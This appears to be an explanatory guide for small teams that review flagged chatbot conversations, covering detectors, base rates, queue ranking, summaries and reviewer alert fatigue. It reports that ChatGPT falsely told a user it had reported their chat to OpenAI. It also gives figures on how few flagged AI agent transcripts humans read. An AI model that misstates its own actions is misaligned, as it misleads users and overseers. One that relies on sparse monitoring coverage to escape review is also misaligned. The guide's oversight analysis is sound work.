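# Human review of flagged chatbot conversations: queues, screens, sampling and reviewer care for small teams

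## Who reads flagged conversations, and how many there are

Human review of flagged chatbot conversations means reading some of the conversations people have with a chatbot after its release, to find those in which something has gone wrong. It is part of trust and safety, the name online services give both to finding and acting on harmful use and to the teams that do it. A team may have hundreds of people at a large company, or two or three at a school or charity. Software selects most of the conversations they read, because there are too many to read them all.

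Few researchers have run experiments on human review of flagged chatbot conversations. A small team that wants evidence about how to arrange its work has to take most of it from social media moderation, medicine, security operations and school monitoring, and judge how well each finding applies.

### From log to decision

A chatbot service keeps a log, which stores each conversation with its time and account. Automated checks called detectors run on the log, or on messages as they arrive, and mark conversations that may be a problem. Each mark is called a flag. A detector can be a keyword rule, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories), or a general language model prompted with a description of what to look for. Users also create flags when they press a report button or complain to the support desk.

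The system then groups related flags into a case, which is the unit a reviewer decides on. A case may hold a single message or a month of conversations from one account. Cases wait in a queue until a reviewer opens them. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act on it (for example, with a warning, a ban or a correction to the bot), or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise.

OpenAI has published two descriptions of how it reviews flagged ChatGPT conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that it routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team" that can ban accounts. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published eight months later, gives more detail. Its list of detectors includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of a file with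 those of known illegal files. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can set a case aside as low risk, find that it breaks the rules, or escalate it for closer review. Signs of serious real-world harm lead to a deeper investigation against structured criteria, and a small number of cases end in a notice to parents or a referral to the police. Users can appeal against a ban.

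Both descriptions set out a procedure, but neither gives the number of flags, the number of reviewers or the time a flag waits, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the flagged material anyone reads promptly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, which reports from inside the company, describes a tiny group that is responsible for millions of messages and cannot keep up. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred cases to law enforcement more than 200 times, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) pointed out that the company gave no baseline for judging that figure.

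Experimental bots such as AskCR are at the other end of the scale. The American nonprofit Consumer Reports built AskCR to answer questions using its own product tests and articles. Consumer Reports' *Building Trust and Safety in Generative AI through Observability* describes a guardrail step that filters each question for safety before the system searches for an answer. Much of what the team learned about problems came from feedback during user testing. People did not know which sources the bot could use, and they disliked its canned replies to questions outside those sources. A student fellow then designed a display of the steps behind each answer, partly so that users could report which step had failed.

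A school that gives its pupils a homework chatbot has a similarly small staff and a harder job. A pupil may tell the chatbot about self-harm late at night, and the person who opens the flag the next morning may be a teacher with a class at nine. The stages are the same as at OpenAI, but one person may have to do all of them, from setting the detector's threshold to phoning a parent.

### Four problems, and the evidence each one needs

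Reviewers look for users in danger, users planning to harm someone else, misuse of the service, and bad answers from the bot. No single detector or way of reading will work for all of these, because the evidence appears in different places.

When a user may be in danger, the reviewer has to judge what state the person is in. Some people say outright that they intend to kill themselves, while others reveal it gradually. OpenAI's 2025 post describes a less obvious danger, in which someone cheerfully tells the bot that they can drive day and night because they believe, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible. A search for suicide keywords would miss this. A reviewer needs quick access to the whole conversation and, if possible, earlier ones. The decision also differs from ordinary enforcement because the person usually hasn't broken a rule that a ban would remedy. In August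 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

Reviewers can seldom identify planned violence from one message because they have to judge the user's intent. People discuss violence in fiction, history, politics and anger, and a novelist could write the same sentence as someone choosing a target. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user may never mention a target, a means or a time, the obvious signs of a plan, in the chat. The company says it has people read the surrounding conversation because an automated system can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant.

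Misuse covers fraud, spam, malicious code, covert political influence campaigns and sexual material involving children. A single conversation can look harmless even when the account's overall activity does not. For example, someone who asks for four thousand product reviews in different voices is probably running a fraud, though a request for one review would be ordinary. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company, which makes the Claude chatbot, runs several classifiers at once, each detecting one type of harm. For some risks, it also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account, to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Reviewers need little context to confirm known images of child abuse, because a hash match identifies the file itself, but the volumes can still be very large. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*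 page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day.

To identify a bad answer, a reviewer needs evidence from the bot's side of the conversation and a standard for what a good answer would have been. The user may not report the problem. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that look for the model's own failures across millions of conversations and quote the faulty passage. Users had complained about some of those failures, but others showed only in a shift of tone, and some appeared to be invisible to the people in the conversation. Even experts differ over what counts as a failure. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, their agreement on whether a reply was desirable ranged from 71 to 77%, so one reviewer's verdict on a delicate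 answer should not carry much weight on its own.

The bot's statements about itself are poor evidence too. Futurism describes a case where ChatGPT insisted to a user that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, which it could not do. The former OpenAI researcher who studied the exchange found it so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left. A reviewer who finds such a claim in a transcript should check the system for the flag and, if the claim is false, treat it as a bad answer in its own right.

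Quality review can have its own staff. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve the models. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) put the number of contractors in the hundreds. A small organisation has no separate staff for this, so the same few people will review wrong opening times and suicide threats in one queue.

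The number of flagged conversations depends a good deal on which of these problems an organisation has decided to look for, and a queue may be empty only because nobody has built a detector. The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

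### How rare the serious conversations are

The share of all conversations that really contain the problem sought is its base rate. For the gravest problems it is tiny. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives separate estimates for users and for messages:

| Sign of a problem | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
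|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The suicide figures in the two columns measure slightly different things. The user figure covers explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows also overlap somewhat, because one person can show signs from more than one row.

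Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and estimated that 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026, ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates had held, the counts would have been about 1.35 million and 630,000.

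OpenAI warns that when an event is this uncommon, a small difference in measurement can change the reported number a lot, and it expects its figures to move as its definitions and methods change. For example, a tool that wrongly marked one harmless message in every 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05%, the same as the whole published figure for suicidal messages, even if no such message existed. The estimates are good evidence that these conversations are rare, but much weaker evidence of exactly how rare. They also describe ChatGPT's users, while a school or a crisis charity serves a different population and may have a very different base rate.

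Recall and precision also measure how well a detector finds rare problems. Recall is the share of real problems that get flagged, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are problems. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless conversation. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a more sensitive setting catches more real problems but also flags more harmless conversations. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to get useful recall, but still misses some cases. It said in 2025 that when content got past its automatic blocks, the usual cause was that a classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

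OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, a test that is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, will nearly always find that person. It will also give a positive result to about 100 of the 9,999 who are well.

### A service with 100,000 conversations a week

The same calculation works for an invented chatbot of moderate size that handles 100,000 conversations a week. Of these, 100 are serious, meaning that a competent reviewer would want to act on them. This base rate of 0.1% is the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's figures for users, though OpenAI did not publish a rate per conversation. The detector flags 80% of the serious conversations and 2% of the harmless ones.

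| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 80 divided by 2,078, or 3.8%. In general form, with b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Precision is low here mainly because serious conversations are rare. If a supplier tested the same detector on a collection in which half the conversations were serious, as is convenient when building a test, precision would be 97.6%. A team buying a detector should therefore ask what share of the test conversations were serious before it believes any claim about precision.

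The service has three reviewers. Each reads for four hours a day, five days a week, at 12 cases an hour, or five minutes a case. For simplicity, each flag counts as one case. Together the reviewers can read 720 cases a week.

The three reviewers cannot read every conversation, because at that pace 100,000 conversations would take 8,333 hours a week and about 417 reviewers. If they ignored the detector and read 720 conversations a week at random, they would find fewer than one serious conversation a week on average.

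About one in 26 flagged conversations is serious, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole log. Even so, reading all 2,078 flagged conversations would take about 173 hours, and the team has 60. That would require nine reviewers, and the team has three. They can read 35% of the flagged conversations, and if they choose at random, they will reach about 28 of the 100 serious ones. Another 52 will be flagged but not read. The detector misses the remaining 20, which the team can find only by also sampling unflagged conversations.

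The detector would have to flag about 0.64% of harmless conversations, instead of 2%, to keep the queue to 720 readings without losing any recall. A second, slower automated check on the flagged conversations might come close to that. Raising the detector's threshold would also shorten the queue, but it would remove some of the 80 real cases along with the false alarms.

If nothing changes, the queue grows by 1,358 cases a week and reaches 5,432 after four weeks. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a message from someone in danger that arrives at that point will wait more than seven weeks before anyone reads it.

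## Turning flags into a ranked queue

The three reviewers in the example can read 720 cases a week, but the detector sends them 2,078. A team can close most of that gap by changing how it turns raw flags into an ordered list, before anyone opens a conversation.

### One case for each account or incident

Raw flags contain repeats. Two detectors may mark the same message, and the user may report it as well. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes a simulator of Facebook's review queues, says a post that two people report at different times produces two review jobs. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) says automation helps the company deal with identical reports together, so reviewers don't keep deciding the same thing.

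Grouping near-duplicates can save far more work. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that started with 400 million advertising images. It removed repeats and unlikely candidates, then had a language model review a sample of about 400,000 from the rest. The system copied each verdict to similar images. It labelled roughly twice as many images as an older model, with better precision.

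Copying verdicts works for advertisements because the same image breaks the same rule wherever it appears. A chatbot team could also copy verdicts for pasted spam, or for a prompt shared online to get round the bot's restrictions. It shouldn't copy them for messages expressing distress, because two people who type the same sentence may be in very different levels of danger.

The next step is to group flags by account, or by incident when several accounts are involved. Someone who writes about self-harm five times in an evening should appear in the queue once, with all five conversations attached. Otherwise three reviewers may each read a fragment and dismiss it. Grouping by incident also shows when 300 users have received the same wrong answer about a medicine, which is a larger case than a single wrong answer. The running example still counts each flag as one case, because the reduction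 in workload depends on how often flags cluster.

### A second check on the flagged conversations

A second-stage check is a slower, more careful automated assessment of what the first detector flagged. Services usually split the work into two stages to save money. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video platform where a cheap model discards low-risk uploads and a large model, too expensive to run on everything, classifies the rest. A service with 2,078 flags a week can probably afford to run a strong language model on the full text of each flagged conversation.

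Suppose the check keeps 95% of the real problems and drops 90% of the false alarms:

| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to reviewers | 76 | 200 | 276 |
| Dismissed | 4 | 1,798 | 1,802 |
| All flagged | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 |

The check raises precision from 3.8% to about 28%. Before the check, the odds that a flagged conversation was serious were about 1 to 25. The check keeps 95% of the serious conversations and 10% of the others, which multiplies the odds by 9.5, to about 1 to 2.6. Reading all the remaining flags takes 23 hours instead of 173, and the reviewers see 76 serious conversations instead of the 28 they would reach by picking flags at random. The check wrongly dismisses four serious conversations, in addition to the 20 that the detector never flagged. Those four are among the 1,802 dismissed conversations, and the team will find them only by sampling that pile.

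Results from working systems fall on both sides of these assumed rates. The closest match to a chatbot is a telehealth system. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) tested a two-stage filter on 102,471 patient messages to Cerebral, an American online mental health provider. About one message in 180 was a crisis. A list of 275 words and phrases let through 9,795 messages, of which fewer than 6% were crises. A simple statistical classifier then dropped 97% of the remaining harmless messages and kept about 97% of the crises, for a final precision of 66%. This left the crisis specialists with roughly 26 messages a day. The true recall may be somewhat lower, because the researchers counted a message as harmless if neither the system nor the staff had flagged it.

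The gain was smaller at the image-sharing site Pinterest. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second-stage model that handles only the items cheaper models could not settle. It raised the share passed without human review from 20% to 42% and reviewers' productivity by 26%, but it missed an estimated 13% of the bad items. Pinterest was looking for low-quality content, where a miss does little damage. In the running example, the same miss rate would mean missing about ten of the 80 serious conversations.

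A second check adds little if it repeats the first detector's mistakes. It should use information the detector lacked, such as the whole conversation or the account's history. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), from Google, sets two conditions that a small team can copy. A language model has to reach a minimum recall before it may remove cases from the queue, and a user's appeal against its decision should never go back to the same model.

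### What a threshold costs

Most checks produce a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which a case goes to a person. Here are three possible settings for the example, with invented rates for the high and low ones:

| Threshold | Serious cases kept, of 80 | False alarms kept | Cases to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68 | 100 | 168 | 14 |
| Middle | 76 | 200 | 276 | 23 |
| Low | 79 | 500 | 579 | 48 |

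Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches eight more serious cases and adds 100 false alarms, or about 12 for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low catches three more and adds 300 false alarms, or 100 for each extra case.

How many false alarms are worth reading depends on how bad a miss is. At Cerebral, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20. If scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of cases scored 0.3 are real, this implies a threshold of 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.05. Cerebral used 0.01, so a team should test the calculated threshold on its own labelled cases.

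At 20 to one, the example team would choose the middle setting. The low setting would also fit into its 60 hours, and a team especially worried about misses might prefer it. But that would leave only 12 hours for everything else, and 86% of the queue would be false alarms, which tends to dull reviewers' attention.

### Which case comes first

When reviewers have 276 cases and can read 720, the order of the queue mostly affects how soon they read each case. In a week when flags triple, they can't read every case, so the order also determines which ones they read.

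Meta, Facebook's parent company, ranks content by the severity of the harm, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. A private chat has no audience, so speed of spread drops out. What takes its place is the speed at which help loses its value:

priority = p × S × L

Here p is the probability that the case is real. S is its severity, meaning the harm that prompt action could prevent, scored from 0 to 100. L is the share of that benefit lost if the case waits 24 hours. If the benefit halves every h hours, L = 1 − 2^(−24/h).

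Suppose two cases are waiting at nine on a Tuesday morning. In Case A, a user wrote what may be a goodbye message ten minutes ago. The wording is vague, so p is only 0.30, but S is 100 and the benefit of acting halves every 12 hours, which makes L 0.75. Case B, which arrived on Monday, is an account that is almost certainly being used to write messages for an investment scam. Its p is 0.90 and its S is 40, and the benefit of acting halves every week, which makes L 0.094.

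| Ranking rule | Case A | Case B | Read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Tuesday | Monday | B |
| Detector score alone | 0.30 | 0.90 | B |
| p × S | 30 | 36 | B |
| p × S × L | 22.5 | 3.4 | A |

The severities and half-lives are judgements that the team should agree on in advance for each type of case. They don't need to be exact. For example, Case A would still come first if its benefit halved only every five days. When cases differ a lot in length, the team can divide each score by the expected reading time, much as Facebook weighs the harm a review prevents against the effort it takes. If Case A takes ten minutes to read and Case B takes five, their scores are 2.25 and 0.68 per minute.

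First-come order is the easiest to improve on. Before Cerebral introduced its filter, patients' messages waited more than nine hours on average for a response. Afterwards, the median time to a specialist's triage was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Most of that remaining wait was due to the software running only every ten minutes, since specialists usually dealt with a message within a minute of seeing it. The comparison has no control group and sets an average against a median, but these weaknesses are unlikely to account for such a large change. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service, where a model that moved high-risk texters forward cut their median wait from eight minutes to three.

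Ranking by detector score alone is better than nothing, but it favours the violations that are easiest to detect. LinkedIn has used this method, according to Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*. They ran a simulation with the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos and invented probabilities of violation. The score alone did worse than rules that also counted views, which measure the harm of delay on a public platform. A more elaborate rule capped predicted future views, so that a few videos that might become popular could not displace everything else, and it saved a further 11 to 20% of reviewer hours. A chatbot team shouldn't expect that saving, since nobody views a private chat and the simulated reviewers could reach at most a fifth of the queue. But a case's place in the queue should still depend on how much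 harm a delay would do.

The rule also needs an accurate estimate of p. Scores from different detectors are not comparable, and a detector can become less reliable within months. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022) describe how Meta combines many detectors' scores into one calibrated score for this reason. A small team can estimate p roughly by tallying how many of each detector's recent flags reviewers confirmed. If they confirmed 4 of the last 50 flags from a keyword rule, new flags from that rule start with a p of 0.08.

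Labels can be wrong as well as scores. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) proves that ranking a case by the harm from delay for its predicted category is not optimal when the classifier makes mistakes. Its rule averages the harm across the categories the case might belong to, weighted by their probability. Suppose that among cases labelled "self-harm", 25% are self-harm, with a harm score of 75 per day of delay, 15% are milder distress, with a score of 20, and the rest are harmless. Each case with that label then scores 21.75 instead of 75. The proof assumes a queue running close to capacity, but the averaging is sensible in a quieter one too.

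### Cases that never reach the top

Under strict ranking, reviewers always take the highest-scoring case, so a low-ranked case may wait forever if new urgent cases keep arriving. Queueing theorists call this starvation. In the example, without the second-stage check, the 1,358 lowest-ranked flags each week would go unread, and most of them might be of the same type, such as bad answers.

Makhijani and colleagues tested two remedies at Facebook. One adds a term to the priority score that grows with waiting time. If the example team added two points a day, Case B would outrank a new case like Case A after about ten days. In Facebook's simulation, a larger waiting term reduced missed deadlines but made the most urgent jobs wait longer.

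The other remedy reserves a share of reviewers' time for lower-ranked queues. The simulation compared strict order with a 60:40 split between groups of queues. Strict order prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better when there were more reviewers, because they reached valuable jobs that strict order had left at the bottom. Facebook disguised the scales, so the size of either effect is unknown. A team of three reviewers could reasonably start by spending a tenth of its reading time, or 72 cases a week, on the oldest cases, whatever their rank.

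### Readers and time limits

Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes sending content to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge before ranking it. Three people can do this with a few rules, as long as at least two can review each type of case. If only one reviewer handles self-harm, those cases will wait whenever that person is ill.

Each severity then needs a time limit, counted from the moment the case enters the queue to the decision. One possible set for the example, again with invented volumes, is:

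| Severity | Cases a week | First reader | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible danger to life | 16 | Reviewer with crisis training | 30 minutes, at any hour |
| Serious harm to others, such as fraud | 60 | Reviewer who knows the abuse type | One working day |
| Minor misuse and bad answers | 200 | Any reviewer | One week |

The first limit is the hardest to meet, and ranking the queue is not enough to meet it. If all three reviewers work the same four hours each working day, they cover only 20 of the week's 168 hours. If cases arrive evenly, 14 of the 16 most urgent ones will come in when nobody is reading. Staggered shifts would cover 60 hours, but about ten of the 16 would still arrive outside them. Cases at the top severity level therefore need to trigger an alert to somebody's phone.

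Limits also fail when a team has no spare time. In one Facebook simulation, moving a queue to another site raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait from 189 to 1,343 seconds. The example team needs 23 of its 60 hours for the ranked queue, and it should avoid lowering the threshold to fill the other 37.

### Risk that no single conversation shows

Every step so far begins with a flag on one conversation, but some risks never produce a flag. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to someone planning harm, and that person's conversations are five times as likely as other people's to contain a certain kind of remark. One such remark raises the probability to about 0.5%, far too low to flag. Four of them, in four separate conversations, raise it to about 38% if the remarks are independent. Remarks by one person are usually related, so the real figure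 would be lower, but a detector that checks one conversation at a time cannot combine them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same difficulty, in which a later request can look harmless to a system that lacks the earlier conversation. The company now has a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT uses when it answers. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a reason for any reviewer who relies on such a summary to open the original conversation.

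Anthropic already summarises activity account by account, and has published the fullest description of how to do this for human review. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how the company monitored a new feature that let Claude operate a computer. In its example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single request doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks.

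The method summarises activity at two levels. First, a language model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and include images, into a few hundred tokens. Each interaction summary has a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt. The model then reads them together, usually all from one account, and writes a usage summary. The usage summary breaks the account's activity into types, analyses possible harms, and cites representative interactions so that a person can check its conclusions.

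Besides a summary, the team needs a way to choose which accounts to read, so the prompt also defines tiers of harm, with examples of behaviour for each. The model assigns a tier, which determines what goes to a reviewer. It also has instructions to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions leave out, which is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

The reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited prompts and then a random sample of the account's other prompts, because the model chose the citations and a few alarming ones might misrepresent the account. If a fifth of an account's prompts are part of a fraud, ten random prompts will include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only 2% are, the chance is 18%, so a clean sample is weak evidence that rare violations are absent. Anthropic used the reviewers'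 decisions to measure the precision and recall of the harm tiers and to improve the prompt.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the interaction summaries by comparing them with the original interactions, which came from both real use and staged attacks. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (nothing invented) and completeness (nothing important left out). They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide about harm, including some with minor faults.

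These are good results for a model from 2024, but they cover only the first level. At a 4% failure rate, a usage summary built from 200 interactions would draw on about eight poor summaries. Anthropic calls the usage summaries "highly reliable" in practice but gives no figure for them. The reviewer's checks also miss any summary that makes a bad account look innocent, because nobody opens the prompts behind it. They expose only summaries that make an innocent account look bad. A small team that adopts the method should read the prompts behind a few reassuring summaries each week, and read them before the summaries, which can influence how a reader interprets the prompts.

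### How few flagged transcripts people read

The most heavily filtered queues with published figures come from AI companies' monitoring of the AI agents that write code and do research inside the company, not from customer chats. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' disclosures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to further review.

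In the running example, people read 276 of 2,078 flagged conversations, or about one in eight. A ratio like Anthropic's would leave the three reviewers with one conversation a week. The automated filters would then make nearly all the decisions, and reading so few conversations could teach reviewers very little about what the filters discard.

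## Alert fatigue and missed rare cases

Before the second-stage check, 96% of the flagged conversations in the running example are harmless, so the three reviewers would spend most of each week dismissing cases. This work can lead to three kinds of error. Reviewers may develop alert fatigue, responding less to alerts because there are so many or because the same ones keep coming back. They may overlook a serious case because serious cases are rare. Or they may start to treat milder conversations as serious. Only the first is fatigue, and rest won't correct the third, because the reviewer's idea of a serious case has changed.

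### Too many alerts and too many repeats

Much of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, who found that clinicians override between 49 and 96% of such alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because clinicians often have information about the patient that the software lacks. Similarly, a chatbot reviewer who dismisses 96% of the flags in the example may be making no mistakes.

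Ancker and colleagues looked for alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as a flu vaccine falling due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. If clinicians were overloaded, those with more alerts, more repeats or more complicated patients should accept fewer of them. If clinicians got used to an alert, acceptance of a new one should start high and then fall.

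The results were mostly consistent with overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder for the same patient in the same year). About a quarter of all reminders were repeats, and clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination lost acceptance after an early peak, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then.

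This was an observational study, and nobody checked which overrides were wrong. Clinicians may have dismissed a repeat because the first dismissal was right. Six reminders are also too few to rule out habituation. Embi and Leonard, whom Ancker and colleagues cite, found habituation to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, with responses falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues, which sent public health messages to health workers, gives firmer evidence that the number of messages matters. Each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

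Hospital alerts interrupt other work. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. These findings therefore apply better to a reviewer whose phone rings at night, or to a teacher who receives a flag during a lesson, than to someone who has set aside four hours to read a queue.

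Security operations centres, where analysts work through alerts about possible attacks on a computer network, are closer to a review queue. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022). Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. They also interviewed 21 people at seven centres, one of whom put the share of false alarms at 99%. Most of the false alarms were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly detects something innocent. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database.

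A chatbot detector has the same problem when it correctly finds violent language in a novelist's murder scene. Analysts said that checking such alarms was tedious and wore them out, but the study relied on their accounts and did not measure their accuracy over time. Senior managers also helped recruit the participants.

Field measurements of security analysts are scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 works and found that few of the proposed systems had been tested in working centres. An earlier review by Tariq and colleagues (2025) grouped much of the same literature by whether software automates the analyst's work, supports it or shares it. Ndichu and colleagues suggest measuring both the share of alerts that nobody decides and the drop in analysts' accuracy during a shift.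 A small team should keep these measures separate, because without the second-stage check the example team would leave 65% of its flags undecided even if its reviewers never tired.

### Why people miss rare problems

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target in a laboratory version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

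Experience does not prevent reviewers from missing rare cases. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists read cancer images in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common. Both settings used the same cancer images, so image difficulty cannot explain the difference.

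How often each type of target appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players in their study looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is used to finding fraud may therefore miss the year's only credible threat to a school. The threat's seriousness may not make it much easier to spot, since *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* found that people missed rare threatening targets as readily as rare harmless ones.

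Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for a miss. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how serious each case looks, and passes it on for a closer look if the impression is strong enough. Serious cases look worse on average, but some harmless cases look worse than some serious ones. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

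d′ = z(share of serious cases passed on) − z(share of harmless cases passed on)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The decision threshold is how serious a case must seem before the reviewer passes it on. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages, a reviewer passes on 84% of serious cases and 16% of harmless ones. A stricter threshold lowers both percentages without changing how well the reviewer can tell the two groups apart.

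When targets are rare, the main change is that people need more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds were much stricter for rare targets, with a standardised difference of 1.8, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in threshold, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.8. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of images, a range that includes the example's 3.8%. But all the comparisons involved visual search, which is a different task from reading a conversation for five minutes.

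### The best threshold for a queue

A stricter threshold can be reasonable when serious cases are rare, because most suspicious-looking cases will be harmless. How strict it should be depends on the share of the queue that is serious, q, and on the cost of each mistake:

β = ((1 − q) / q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A reviewer should pass a case on for a closer look when its content is at least β times as likely in a serious case as in a harmless one. If missing a serious case and passing on a harmless one are equally bad, β is 25 for the unfiltered queue, where 3.8% of cases are serious, and 2.6 for the filtered queue, where 28% are. If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary closer look, the ratio used earlier to set the detector's threshold, β falls to 1.25 for the unfiltered queue and 0.13 for the filtered one.

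For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the best thresholds give these results:

| Queue | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Serious cases passed on | Harmless cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% serious | Equal | 27% | 0.5% |
| 3.8% serious | 20 times | 81% | 13% |
| 28% serious | Equal | 70% | 7% |
| 28% serious | 20 times | 98% | 51% |

A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will miss almost three-quarters of the serious cases in the unfiltered queue. A reviewer who dismissed every case there would be right 96% of the time, so a team shouldn't judge reviewers by the percentage of decisions they get right.

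Telling reviewers how much harm a miss can do should help, but probably not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that rarity still affected them more than reward did. A second-stage check that raises the share of serious cases changes what reviewers expect to see. It may also make their job harder, because it removes the most obviously harmless cases first and could leave a queue where serious and harmless cases are more difficult to tell apart (a lower d′).

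### When the standard widens

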